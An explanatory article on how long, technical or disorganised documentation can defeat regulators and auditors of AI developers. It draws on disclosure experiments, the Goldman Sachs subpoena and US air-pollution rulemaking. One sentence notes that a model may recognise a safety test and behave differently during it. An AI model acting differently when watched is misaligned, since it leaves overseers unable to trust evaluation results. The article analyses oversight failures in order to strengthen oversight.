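# Technical Complexity as a Shield Against Oversight in AI Audits and Regulation

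## How documents can defeat the people meant to check them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly answer to outsiders who want to know whether those systems are safe, lawful and fair. These outsiders rely mostly on documents, most of which the companies write. A developer can therefore meet a disclosure rule and still leave the reader unable to judge the system, because the material is too long, too technical or too scattered to use. Some developers may intend this, but it can also happen unintentionally when the file is large and the deadline is short. Lawyers, sociologists and scholars of organisations described the problem in other fields well before it reached AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

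### Who checks AI developers, and what they read

An overseer is anyone whose job is to check a developer from outside its chain of command. Regulators do this with legal powers. Hired auditors compare a system with a fixed standard, independent evaluators test the system itself, and courts usually get involved last, after someone alleges harm.

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish external audits from internal ones, which a company's own staff carry out. Internal auditors seldom share their results with outsiders, who tend not to regard these auditors as independent. External auditors examine datasets, models, technical documentation and system logs, and they may interview staff. In the European Union, "notified bodies" do some of this work. These are independent organisations that member states appoint to check whether high-risk AI systems comply with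 the AI Act. They read the technical documentation, review the provider's risk management, and run tests.

Nearly everything on that list comes from the developer. Documentation here means whatever a developer writes or hands over to show what a system is and how it was tested, from raw logs to the system cards that leading developers publish with new models. The developer trained the model, chose the tests and kept whatever logs exist. An outsider would need the model, the data and a great deal of computing power to recreate that record. The law often leaves outsiders dependent on the developer. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI and reports that the EU Act lets providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, with biometric identification as the exception. As of early 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government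 body that tests the most capable models, could not compel a developer to disclose anything. Even an evaluator who runs independent tests needs the developer's documents to learn which version of the model is being tested and which safeguards are switched on.

### Secrecy, omission, volume and difficulty

Four different obstacles can prevent an overseer from learning a fact, and people often conflate them by using words such as "opaque" or "black box".

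Secrecy means that the developer has the information but will not release it. Rost's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US state courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess the model, but trade-secret protection prevents reviewers from examining it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method. It let judges keep using the scores, but required written warnings and barred judges from letting a score determine the sentence. The court knew what information it lacked, and an overseer who knows this can demand the information.

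Omission is harder to notice because the relevant fact is missing from the document, either because the developer left it out or because nobody wrote it down. *Managing Opacity* (Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi, 2016) gives the example of a meeting whose organisers deliberately excluded people who would normally attend. If the minutes do not mention the exclusion, later readers cannot discover it from them.

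Volume and technical difficulty can both hide a fact that is present in the material. A file can be too large to read even if every page is plain, and a single page can stop a reader who lacks the training. Cronin draws the same distinction in *The secrecy−transparency dynamic* when discussing open-government schemes, whose vast releases of data may be unintelligible "due to either their technicality or their overwhelming scale". Both obstacles increase the time, money and expertise a reader needs to find and understand what matters, but they need different remedies. Extra clerks help with volume but hardly at all with difficulty. Demanding fuller disclosure, which is the right answer to secrecy and sometimes to omission, makes the volume problem worse.

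In Rost's summary, the sociologist Jenna Burrell had earlier traced the opacity of algorithms to three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy (the gap between people who write code and people who do not), and the way machine-learning algorithms work at scale. The third affects experts too, since someone who can read a model's code and every learned number in it may still be unable to explain a particular output. Burrell wanted to match each source to its own remedy. But she was writing about algorithms, and documents raise a separate problem. A developer could write a clear ten-page account of the tests on a model whose inner workings nobody understands, or bury a simple formula in a thousand pages.

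Rost extends Burrell's third source of opacity from algorithms to institutions and calls it "complexity opacity". Each component may be comprehensible, but there are too many components, or too many ways they combine, for the overseeing institution to review. Rost's example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices containing AI by early 2025. Its reviewers can assess any one of them, but even if nobody is hiding anything, the whole portfolio strains an agency facing workforce cuts of about 15% while submissions increase. The agency can rank devices by risk or delegate some of the work, but the devices it does not reach remain unreviewed.

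The parallel to one developer's file is loose, because the load comes from many firms at once. Complexity has also not defeated oversight there. Rost still rates the agency the strongest of the six arrangements on accountability, in part because it can recall a product, though the ratings are one analyst's judgments, offered as hypotheses. Rost also identifies forms of opacity that better paperwork would not fix. If a model recognises a safety test and behaves differently during it, even a perfectly ordered file will contain results that do not hold outside the test.

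### Visibility is not transparency

Stohl and colleagues argue that making more information visible can make an organisation's decisions harder to follow, which they call the transparency paradox. They distinguish visibility from transparency, though people use the two words interchangeably and most assume that both increase together. Information is visible when someone has recorded and stored it (availability), someone with authority has approved its release (approval), and outsiders can find and interpret it without too much effort (accessibility). An organisation is transparent when outsiders can follow the chain of activity and decisions that led to an outcome.

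Inadvertent opacity arises when an organisation discloses so much information that the important part is hidden, though nobody meant to hide it. Strategic opacity arises when an organisation bound by disclosure rules deliberately releases so much that readers spend their time on trivia while it appears to comply. Poor arrangement can have a similar effect even when the amount of information is not excessive. In the early 1970s the library of the London School of Economics had three separate catalogues, one of which listed books in the order in which they had arrived. A reader looking for a particular book in that catalogue had to go through the list.

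The paradox may be a matter of definition. Stohl and colleagues count effort and interpretive skill as parts of accessibility, so a file that nobody can get through in time ought to score low on visibility already. The survey evidence does not settle this. *Assessing Organizational Information Visibility* (ter Hoeven, Stohl and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 395 full-time employees in two samples about their own employers. It found visibility and transparency to be distinct but closely related, with a standardised coefficient of 0.74 in the second sample, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. This fits the usual assumption that transparency rises with visibility, rather than the paradox. However, employees rating their own employer are in a different position from an overseer facing a company with something to lose, and a linear relationship would not reveal a fall in transparency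 at very high levels of visibility.

In the survey, helping people to retrieve and interpret information had the strongest correlation with transparency, at 0.70, while sharing information because the law demands it had the weakest, at 0.30.

### Thirty million pages, and 2.5 billion

In *The Black Box Society*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015) lists three strategies for keeping outsiders out. "Real" secrecy is a barrier such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy is a duty of silence, such as the one that stops a bank employee from revealing customers' balances. Obfuscation is a deliberate attempt at concealment once secrecy has failed, and his example is a hypothetical firm that answers a request for information with 30 million pages to waste the investigator's time. Pasquale also warns that disclosure rules can provoke complexity that defeats them, as when financiers responded to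 such rules with more complicated transactions. He thinks regulators should limit this complexity directly when it brings no substantial gain in efficiency.

A real dispute came close to his example. In June 2010 the US commission investigating the financial crisis announced a subpoena against the bank Goldman Sachs. *Goldman Sachs subpoenaed by crisis panel* (Ellis, 2010) reported that the bank had begun to produce five terabytes of documents, the equivalent of 2.5 billion pages, and that the commission called this a deliberate effort to hinder its work. Goldman replied that it was committed to providing the information. Truthout's *Vowing Not to Be 'Chumps,' Financial Inquiry Subpoenas Goldman's Records* reported that the commission had a staff of 50 and complained that Goldman had supplied no index. The commission's final report was due in six months, but even if the staff had divided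 the pages evenly and read one a second, day and night, they would have needed 19 months.

The page count is converted from bytes, at the rate of 500 million pages per terabyte given in Newsday's *Goldman floods crisis commission with documents*, and may be far higher than the number of pages anyone would have wanted to read. The commission's vice chairman, Bill Thomas, also said that some of the requested information appeared to be missing despite the volume, and the subpoena asked for the names of customers whom Goldman had previously identified only by number.

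### An illustration: one decisive page in 10,000

In a hypothetical case, a developer hands over 10,000 pages, one of which contains the fact that would change the overseer's decision. The reviewer has time to read 400 pages and, with no guide to the file, picks them at random. The chance of finding the decisive page is 4%.

Now suppose that the point emerges only from three separate pages: a reassuring test result, a note that the testers had an extra safeguard switched on, and a table showing that the developer released the system without it. The chance of reading all three is

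(400/10,000) × (399/9,999) × (398/9,998) ≈ 0.000064,

or about 0.006%, roughly one in 16,000. The reviewer has a chance of about 11.5% of seeing at least one of them, so a reviewer who finds anything will probably find a lone fragment that looks harmless. To have an even chance of reading all three, the reviewer would have to get through some 7,900 pages.

| Reviewer reads 400 pages | One decisive page | All three pages |
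|---|---|---|
| At random, from 10,000 | 4% | 0.006% |
| At random, from 20,000 | 2% | 0.0008% |
| At random, from 2,000 search results that include the decisive pages | 20% | 0.8% |
| With a correct index | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the length of the file takes the developer very little effort, and it cuts the chance that a reviewer finds all three pages the point depends on to an eighth. A correct index removes the problem, because the reviewer can turn straight to the right pages. But the developer usually writes the index too, and a single misfiled page brings the problem back while the reviewer believes the search is complete.

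Keyword search makes the length of a file much less of an obstacle, but the reviewer depends much more on knowing the right word. If the decisive page contains a rare term that the reviewer thinks of, finding it in 10,000 pages is hardly more work than finding it in 100. Searching for a common term only reduces the number of pages to read, as in the table. Search can also miss scanned pages that have no machine-readable text, or a test that the developer's engineers knew by an internal nickname. Stohl and colleagues use the term "directory knowledge" for an awareness of what information is available, and a reviewer without it does not know what to search for. In the three-page case, the reviewer must also suspect a connection before searching for its parts. A language model that reads the whole file and searches by meaning would reduce the need to know the right word, but the reviewer would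 need a way to check what the model had missed. Neither tool can retrieve a fact that the developer left out.

### Four questions, and the trouble with intent

An observer can ask of any such case whether the decisive fact was in the material, how much work it took to find, who had to do that work, and what evidence there is of intent. If the fact was missing, the problem was secrecy or omission rather than volume or difficulty, and better organisation could not have helped. It matters who does the work because a developer who knows the file can sort it once, while each overseer who receives it unsorted has to start again.

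Intent is the hardest of the four to establish, because an organization can produce the same mass of documents with or without meaning to obstruct. The Goldman dispute had unusually strong circumstantial evidence. According to Truthout, at least six other investment banks had answered the commission's specific requests, which suggests that a narrower reply was feasible. Thomas saw signs of an agreed strategy, and said Goldman had attributed its incomplete responses to "human error". In its formal notice, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) based the subpoena only on the bank's failure to comply in a timely manner, and did not mention volume or motive. Better proof would probably be in the bank's internal messages, which the bank also controls.

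Innocent explanations are often plausible, too. A company that receives a broad request has reason to send a broad answer, since trimming it risks an accusation of omission. In AI, Verma and colleagues find that developers working on several projects at once often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, so a chaotic file may reflect ordinary habits. Overseers can face the same accusation of burying the other side in documents. *Recent Decisions Limit "Usual Course" Production Under Rule 34* (2009) recounts a lawsuit in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission offered a defendant its investigative databases as it kept them, saying it had no collection arranged by subject. The defendant, who had made 54 specific requests, called this a "document dump".

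In US federal lawsuits, a party that receives disorganised documents can object without proving that the disorder was intentional. Under Rule 34 of the federal rules of civil procedure, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises it, a party must either produce documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organise and label them to match the request. A 1991 committee note from the Maine courts explains that the drafters added this provision in 1980 to stop parties from deliberately mixing critical documents with others. The rule nevertheless governs the form of the production, whatever the intent. It is only a partial remedy, because the records a party keeps in the usual course of business may themselves be disorganised.

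The reviewer in the illustration has the same 4% chance whether the developer padded the 10,000 pages on purpose or never sorted them. Motive does matter for blame and punishment, and for predicting what the developer will do next. One who buried a fact deliberately will probably look for a way around the next rule on format, while a careless one may follow it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner's idea of "information capture", in which a party gains control of a regulatory decision through excessive or needlessly burdensome information, applies whether or not the party intends it.

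## A laboratory experiment on truthful but complicated reports

Because intent is hard to prove, economists have designed a laboratory game in which there is no honest reason to make a report complicated. The game also tests a theoretical argument that hiding bad news in a complicated report should not work.

### Why clear reports ought to win

Suppose a sender privately knows a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and must report it truthfully. The sender wants the receiver's guess to be as high as possible, and can make the report either clear or so complicated that the receiver learns nothing from it.

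If every sender chooses complexity, the receiver can do no better than guess the average, 5.5. Senders holding 6 to 10 would do better with a clear report, so they switch. A complicated report now means 5 or less, and the receiver guesses 3, the average of the remaining numbers. Senders holding 4 and 5 then switch too. The average falls to 2, so the sender holding 3 switches, and then to 1.5, so the sender holding 2 switches. Only the sender holding 1 has nothing to gain from a clear report.

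Economists call this process unraveling. They worked it out around 1980 for sellers who could choose whether to reveal the quality of their goods. For oversight, it implies that developers with good results would write clearly, without any rule on format, if regulators treated every unreadable file as a sign of bad results. The argument assumes that receivers draw this sceptical conclusion and that writing clearly takes the sender no extra effort or money.

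### Twenty numbers that add up to three

Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, tested this with 294 people aged 25 or under in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 30 rounds, a computer put the players into new pairs, made one player in each pair the sender and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender chose only the length of the report, from 1 to 20 numbers. The computer then filled the report with random whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number, so senders could not lie or pick confusing figures.

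For a secret number of 3, the shortest report would simply be "3". A report of the maximum length might be:

7, −4, 10, −9, 2, −6, 5, 8, −10, 3, −4, 6, −7, 0, −8, 9, −3, 5, −5, 4

The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator. If time ran out, the computer entered a random guess. Anyone who reads the −3 as 3 gets a total of 9.

The receiver earned 110 units for an exact guess and lost 54 for the worst possible guess. The sender's payoff depended only on the guess, rising from −54 for a guess of 1 to 110 for a guess of 10. At the end, 150 units were worth a dollar. After each round, both players saw the secret number, the length of the report, the guess and their own payoff. So receivers knew exactly what senders wanted and that a one-number report had always been possible, which is more than most overseers know about a developer.

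### What senders and receivers did

Under full unraveling, senders would have hidden only the 1s. Instead, they used more than five numbers in 57% of their reports and at least 15 in 38%. They used at least 15 numbers for 73% of the 1s, 62% of the 3s, 39% of the 5s and 9% of the 10s.

Length had no other use in the game, so the pattern is strong evidence of intent, though weaker for any single report. Some senders hid high numbers, which was against their own interest. Jin and colleagues attribute some of this to confusion, because the same people were slightly more likely to misread simple reports.

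Most receivers coped, and the median guess was correct for every secret number. The average guess, however, was about 1.2 too high when the number was 1 and 0.4 too low when it was 10. For the 20-number reports, the secret number averaged 3.5 and guesses averaged 4.1. The time limit explains about a quarter of this gap, because receivers ran out of time on nearly 10% of these reports and were assigned a random guess, which averages 5.5. Overseers also face deadlines, but missing one does not produce a random verdict.

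The gains went mainly to senders with bad news. After rescaling the payoffs so that the lowest was zero, Jin and colleagues calculated that senders holding a 2 could expect to earn 71% more than under full unraveling. For senders holding a 5, the advantage was under 2%.

### Naive or overconfident

After the last round, the experimenters asked everyone to estimate the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. They classed the 12.6% who guessed too high as naive about why senders choose complexity. Then 160 of the subjects took a paid test of four 20-number sums and estimated their own scores. Of these, 33.8% were overconfident, estimating higher scores than they got.

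Most subjects were not naive in this sense. They were too suspicious of complicated reports in general, estimating the secret number behind them at 2.5 on average, when the true average was 3.6. Yet they were too trusting of the individual reports they saw during the game, where their guesses averaged 4.2. Overconfidence could explain the difference. Only about one long report in 20 concealed a 7, while more than half concealed a 3 or less, so a receiver who adds up a long report and gets 7 has reason to doubt the sum. A receiver who is sure of the addition guesses 7 anyway.

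A receiver who gets the sum wrong when the secret number is 1 can only guess too high, so ordinary mistakes can look like bias. To separate the two, Jin and colleagues built a structural model, which simulates how a receiver reaches a guess. The simulated receiver knows how often each secret number lies behind a long report, adds up the figures with the error rate seen in the test, combines the total with those odds and makes the guess with the highest expected payoff. A small share of guesses are random, to allow for confusion about the game. The researchers then added naivety, by having 12.6% of receivers treat all ten numbers as equally likely, and overconfidence, by having receivers overrate their addition as much as the test-takers had.

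| Average guess minus secret number, long reports answered in time | Secret number 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real receivers | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Simulated, no bias | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| Simulated, naivety | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| Simulated, overconfidence | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |
| Simulated, both | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.89 |

The simulation without any bias reproduces nearly all the over-guessing of low numbers, so that over-guessing is poor evidence that receivers were gullible. The middle numbers matter more, because the unraveling depends on senders who hold them giving up complexity. Unbiased receivers would have guessed these numbers slightly too low, which gives the sender a reason to be clear. The real receivers guessed them too high, by only a tenth of a point on average, but that is enough to make a sender with a middling number prefer the long report.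 Overconfidence accounts for most of the difference between the real and unbiased guesses, and naivety for very little.

The model describes one average receiver, so it cannot show that the overconfident individuals made the mistakes. In a separate regression, people who were more naive or overconfident guessed higher on long reports. Jin and colleagues also considered whether receivers had become so absorbed in the addition that they forgot the odds, but including this in the model alongside overconfidence did not improve its predictions.

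### Why feedback did not remove the effect

Receivers improved with practice. Their average error on long reports fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. But senders learned too. Those holding a 1 increased the average length of their reports from 14.5 numbers to 16.0, while those holding a 10 cut theirs from 5.8 to 2.5.

The same researchers had run an earlier experiment, published as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), in which senders could withhold the number but could not complicate it. In that experiment, repeated feedback did move behaviour towards the unraveling prediction. Feedback probably helped more there because receivers only had to learn to be suspicious of a missing number, whereas with a complicated report they have to learn to distrust an answer they worked out themselves. Jin and colleagues suggest that overconfident people may resist learning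 this, since other experiments have found that people respond unevenly to good and bad news about their own ability.

Knowing the odds may not be enough either. In a further test, 70 subjects learned exactly how often each answer would occur before they did the sums. When the answer was 1, they overshot by 0.95 on average, compared with 1.33 in the game, but the sample was too small to show whether the improvement was real. Overseers of AI have much less to learn from than these subjects, because they may find out what a file concealed only if something goes wrong.

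### Would a trained auditor do better?

An auditor has several advantages over a student adding numbers under a time limit. Training reduces errors, which leaves a developer less to gain from complexity. An auditor can also send the report back and ask for the total, which the receivers in the experiment could not do. A regulator who can penalise an unreadable file, or refuse approval until the developer rewrites it, can impose the scepticism that the unraveling argument requires. These powers are easiest to use when a shorter version clearly exists, as it always did in the game, but an overseer with a 10,000-page file may not know whether an honest ten-page version is possible.

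The auditor's task is also much harder, and people tend to overestimate their performance most on hard tasks. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. On the hard quizzes, participants got 0.71 questions right on average but believed they had got 1.50. On the easy ones, they got 8.86 right and estimated 8.64. Moore and Healy argue that people have only a rough sense of how they did, so their estimates stay close to the score they expected beforehand.

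If that is right, an auditor is most at risk when a file is harder than it looks. Experience should help, because people judge their own performance better on familiar problems, but AI developers' documents are new and change with each model. Participants in the quizzes also tended to think that others had done better than they had on the hard questions. An auditor who believed the same might ask for a second opinion. Neither experiment tested professionals, so it is not known how far their training offsets the difficulty of their work.

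Jin and colleagues conclude that requiring simplicity can matter as much as requiring truth. *Spin Doctors*, by Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, also supports rules on how information is presented. In their experiment, senders could make truthful but vague statements, and the vagueness fooled receivers who did not think about the sender's motives. When senders had to be precise, fewer of them disclosed anything, but receivers learned more overall, and the naive ones were better off. An overseer who can compel disclosure would avoid that drop in disclosure.

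### Complexity that informs

Long reports in the game gave receivers no information that a short one would not have. Real technical documents are different, since the detail that one reader cannot follow may be what another needs. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) presents a mathematical model that allows for this. A company manager must disclose some news to investors in one of three ways. A simple report is readable by everyone but leaves things out. A complex informative report contains more, but only sophisticated investors can follow it. An obfuscated report is just as hard to read and contains little. All investors can see that a report is complex, but only the sophisticated ones can tell whether the detail means anything. Some managers have no choice about the form of their report, so investors cannot treat complexity as proof of bad news, and the model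 does not unravel.

When the average investor learns more from complex informative reports than from simple ones, managers with very good news choose complex informative reports because they want investors to understand the news as precisely as possible. Managers with very bad news use complexity to obscure it, and those in between write simply. Reports are therefore most complex when the news is very good or very bad, a U-shaped pattern that Aghamolla and Smith also find in company filings. In one version of this outcome, investors on average react favourably to complex reports and unfavourably to simple ones.

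This is a reason for AI overseers not to treat length as a sign of guilt. A developer with excellent safety evidence may need many pages to present it, and a page limit would hurt that developer as well as one that was padding its file. In the model, managers also choose complex reports more often when fewer investors are sophisticated, so an agency that lost its specialists might receive harder files as well as being less able to read them. But a regulator, unlike the investors in the model, can ask the developer for both a summary and the full record.

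### Readers who choose not to read

Skilled readers may also decide that a difficult document is not worth their time. *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity* (Qu, Williams and colleagues, 2025) studies a "beauty contest", a game in which players are rewarded partly for matching one another's answers. Players can analyse an additional disclosure, but only some are able to understand it. A skilled player who acts on it risks giving a different answer from everyone else. The paper proves that in some circumstances skilled players do better by ignoring a disclosure they could have understood, which it calls "coordinated inattention".

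In their laboratory sessions, the reward for matching others made skilled subjects less likely to analyse the disclosure, especially if they thought others would not understand it. The effect largely disappeared when disclosures were simpler, according to *Complex disclosures can backfire, even for sophisticated investors* (2026), a summary of the research from Williams's university, the University of South Florida.

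Investors have a reason to care what other investors think, because those opinions move prices. Auditors are supposed to reach their own conclusions, so the comparison with them is weaker. Still, a specialist on a review panel might skip a technical appendix if the other members had read only the summary and would not understand an objection based on the appendix. Subjects who overrated their own ability were more likely to analyse the disclosure, as were skilled subjects who overrated everyone else's ability. In the number game, overconfidence had the opposite effect.

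## US air-pollution rules and the cost of reading everything

In US environmental regulation, a group that stops reading loses its influence over the rule and usually its right to challenge it in court. The stakes are higher than in laboratory experiments, where a subject who ignores a difficult disclosure risks a few dollars at most. Wagner developed her theory of information capture in this regulatory setting, then examined 90 air-pollution rules with two colleagues to see who had taken part in making them.

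### Capture without corruption

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it. Ordinarily, the industry does this by influencing the agency's officials. A company may offer them gifts or the prospect of a well-paid job, and officials who deal with the same firms every day may come to share the firms' views. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) cites the Minerals Management Service, a US agency whose staff received gifts and job opportunities from the oil companies they oversaw. In the 1970s American courts tried to counter this kind of capture by letting public-interest groups sue over rules, and some judges began to examine agencies' reasoning much more closely.

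Information capture can defeat an honest official determined to resist industry pressure. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that instead of persuading its opponents, a company with enough lawyers and engineers "need only wear them down" with more material than they can read. A company can have the same effect simply by answering every question in full.

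Wagner blames "filter failure", a phrase she takes from the writer Clay Shirky. Nothing in the rulemaking process makes people sort and condense information before submitting it. She says industry is not always responsible, since an agency can overwhelm its critics with a huge file of its own, and a poorly funded group that cares enough about the issue can overwhelm an agency.

### Why the file keeps growing

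The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes most of its rules by publishing a proposal, inviting comments from anyone, and issuing a final version with an explanation. The Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency to consider these comments, and in practice it must answer every significant one. In 1977 a federal appeals court overturned a Food and Drug Administration rule on processing whitefish, partly because the agency had not answered an important technical comment. Even for minor rules, the EPA typically writes more than 100 pages of responses.

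Commenters pay nothing towards the cost of reading what they send, and they face no page limit and have no duty to summarise. A company can attach 500 pages of existing test data to its comment for almost nothing, and the agency then has to pay someone to read them. By contrast, the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency charge people who request documents for the cost of finding and copying them.

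Courts give commenters another reason to write more. Anyone who wants to sue over a rule must normally have raised the same objection during the comment period, in specific and well-documented terms. Learner (2011), a public-interest lawyer replying to Wagner in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, agrees that experienced litigators therefore raise every conceivable point. In a 2004 case about a toxic-air rule, the judges refused to hear several arguments from public-interest groups because the groups had not filed written comments. The groups tried to rely on a state's comments, but the court found these too vague.

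The same courts encourage the agency to write more. Congress asked agencies for a "concise general statement" of each rule's basis and purpose. Judges have rejected rules for explaining too little, but Wagner found no case of a rule rejected for being too long or too technical. Most courts defer to the EPA on technical questions, but the agency cannot predict which judges it will get, so it prepares for the strictest. A very long rule may also exhaust the people who might challenge it.

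As the file grows, taking part costs more, and groups with little money start to drop out. They also gain less from taking part, because they depend on donors and the press, and few people get excited about the details of industrial equipment. One epidemiologist told Wagner that when he explained a series of workplace risks to a reporter, the reporter replied, "but where are the dying orphans?" When these groups leave, the agency loses help sorting the material, because they had a reason to find and point out weak claims in industry submissions. The file then comes mostly from industry, which is also the side most likely to sue.

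Under another court doctrine, the EPA may have to open a new round of comments if it substantially changes a proposal after publishing it. This moves the real negotiation to before publication, because the agency has good reason to settle the contents by then with the companies that know most and sue most often. It does not have to record these early contacts in the public file.

### A leaking tank in 223 pages

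Wagner's main example is a rule from the mid-1990s on toxic vapours from storage tanks at large petrochemical plants. The EPA required most tanks to have tightly sealed lids. To detect worn seals, it required an employee to look at them once a year, though it could have required continuous monitors or regular checks with a gas detector. A company that found a leak had 45 days to repair it and could grant itself two extensions of 30 days each. It kept the inspection records on site and did not have to send them to any regulator. A seal that failed the day after an inspection could therefore leak for more than 15 months without any breach of the inspection schedule.

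All of this was public. The final rule, which also covered other equipment, took up 223 pages and more than 195,000 words in the government's official journal, or about 13 hours of reading at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. Understanding it took much longer, because the EPA had settled more than 100 disputed issues in the rule and prepared at least 15 background documents on the tanks alone. Twenty-two companies and industry associations commented on the tank section, along with two public-interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators.

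The final rule does not explain why the inspections are so lenient or mention that anyone objected. Wagner can only guess at the reasons. The few outside readers may have had too many disputes to follow, and the EPA, with a legal deadline approaching, may have avoided arguing about equipment that the companies understood better than it did. It may also have conceded the point in exchange for agreement on something else. She offers no evidence that a company deliberately tried to hide the issue. The outside groups may also have seen the inspection terms and decided that other disputes mattered more.

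### Ninety rules on toxic air emissions

Wagner and colleagues then studied the whole programme that the rule belonged to, because a single rule is weak evidence. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA had to limit toxic emissions from more than 100 categories of industry, with separate rules for categories such as boat manufacturers and coke ovens. For existing plants, the limit had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12%. The study covers 90 of these rules, nearly the full set, which the agency issued between 1994 and 2009.

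Law students went through the index of each rule's file, where the EPA had logged letters, meetings and telephone calls. They also classified the changes the agency said it had made in response to significant comments. The researchers chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting ordinary capture. If its rules still favoured industry, the rulemaking process was a more likely cause than corrupt staff.

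| | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts per rule before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments per rule on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of all comments | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

The article says that industry had at least 170 times as many informal contacts as public-interest groups, and a review on the legal website Jotwell repeats the figure, but the averages in the table give a ratio of 120 to one. Public-interest groups averaged 0.7 contacts per rule, so at least a quarter of the rules were published without any recorded contact from them. State regulators, who often but not always argued for stricter limits, had about nine contacts per rule.

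Commenters raised about 22 significant issues on each proposal, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule in some way, usually by removing a requirement. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

Public-interest groups were far more active in court. The EPA issued 73% of the rules under court-ordered deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues believe that these groups brought most or all of the lawsuits that led to those deadlines. A deadline suit is cheap and almost always succeeds, because the court only has to decide whether the agency missed a date set by Congress. The strategy made sense because any rule for these pollutants was better than none. But it may have backfired, since an agency in a hurry depends even more on the companies that can answer its questions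 quickly.

### Whether industry's material changed the rules

The rules that attracted more industry comments also underwent more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. This does not establish that the comments caused the changes. Public-interest comments also rose with the number of changes in industry's favour, although environmental groups were presumably not asking for weaker rules. Wagner and colleagues explain that the two kinds of comment tended to increase together. Part of the industry correlation could also have a common cause, since a proposal with many technical mistakes would attract more complaints and need more corrections.

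The measurements are also rough. The EPA seldom named the commenter behind a change, so the researchers assumed that weakening changes came from industry and strengthening ones from public-interest groups. The coders often disagreed about how to classify a change. Their agreement on the least reliable measure scored 0.36, below the researchers' target of at least 0.75. The researchers also could not distinguish a small concession from a large exemption, though fewer than 20% of the changes concerned only paperwork or compliance dates.

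A more basic difficulty is that the study counts contacts and comments rather than pages or hours of reading. Besides the 84 informal contacts, each rule involved an average of 86 communications arising from the EPA's formal requests for information. The agency also started more than a third of the informal correspondence with industry. Much of this traffic was therefore information the EPA wanted. The imbalance could result from information capture, but it could also arise because companies know their own plants and will have to pay for the controls. Better evidence for Wagner's mechanism would be a finding that public-interest groups drop out as files get longer, after allowing for how much is at stake.

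The legal scholar Steven Croley, whom Wagner cites as a critic, found little or no support for the idea that companies control agencies by flooding them with information. He argues that if one group supplies biased material, its rivals can rebut it. Public-interest groups filed no comments on more than half of the 90 rules, which counts against his argument but does not show that the material was biased.

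Some evidence suggests that the EPA conceded more than the law allowed. Environmental groups successfully challenged five of the six rules that opponents litigated to a judgment. They presumably picked their strongest cases, so the other rules may have been sounder. Politics does not easily explain the concessions, because the EPA was, if anything, more willing to weaken rules after industry comments under President Clinton than under George W. Bush.

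The evidence of intent concerns the tactic in general. In a 1978 book on regulation, the economists Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam wrote that a company unable to withhold a damaging fact does best to "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material". A corporate lawyer later told the researcher Cary Coglianese that companies build a record "to sort of overwhelm the agency". These remarks show that people in the business understood how volume could help them, but neither is evidence that any company used it deliberately on one of the 90 rules.

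### How courts make the sender do the sorting

Judges are much stricter about what they read themselves. As Wagner points out, appeals courts limit the length of written arguments, even setting the margins and type size, and they limit speaking time. At trial, Rule 403 of the federal rules of evidence lets a judge exclude relevant material if the risk of confusion, delay or needless repetition substantially outweighs its value. Rule 34 applies earlier, when the two sides exchange evidence, and governs how they must organise the documents they hand over. A lawyer with a weak filing system or too many arguments has to deal with the problem before the judge sees the case.

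When the same judges review an agency's rule, they receive a record that nobody was required to organize. One federal appeals court called a record of more than 10,000 pages "a sump". Another complained of a jumble of letters, advertisements and drafts that ran to almost 2,000 pages with no index.

The court rules would need some changes to work at an agency. In a lawsuit, an opponent will usually point out what a summary leaves out, but the EPA often hears from only one side. The EPA also writes rules for entire industries, which may require more technical detail than deciding a case. Learner still thinks agencies could borrow the way trial judges manage cases, by telling the parties early which issues matter and keeping them to those. He would start by training officials to do this, since it needs no new law.

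### Wagner's reforms, and what a page limit might lose

Wagner's main proposal would change how courts review rules. If a balanced range of groups had taken part, courts would defer to the agency. If one side had dominated the process and then sued, courts would presume strongly against that side. But if a group with a real interest in the rule lacked the money or expertise to take part, courts would examine the rule closely on its behalf. A company would then gain less from driving other readers away, because their absence would count against it in court.

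She would also have the government appoint advocates for people who otherwise have no representation, or pay for groups to take part. Another proposal would let a small team inside the agency draft the first version of a rule without hearing from any interested party. She would reward companies for exposing gaps in the rules that benefit their competitors, since a rival has the knowledge and the motive to work through an enormous file.

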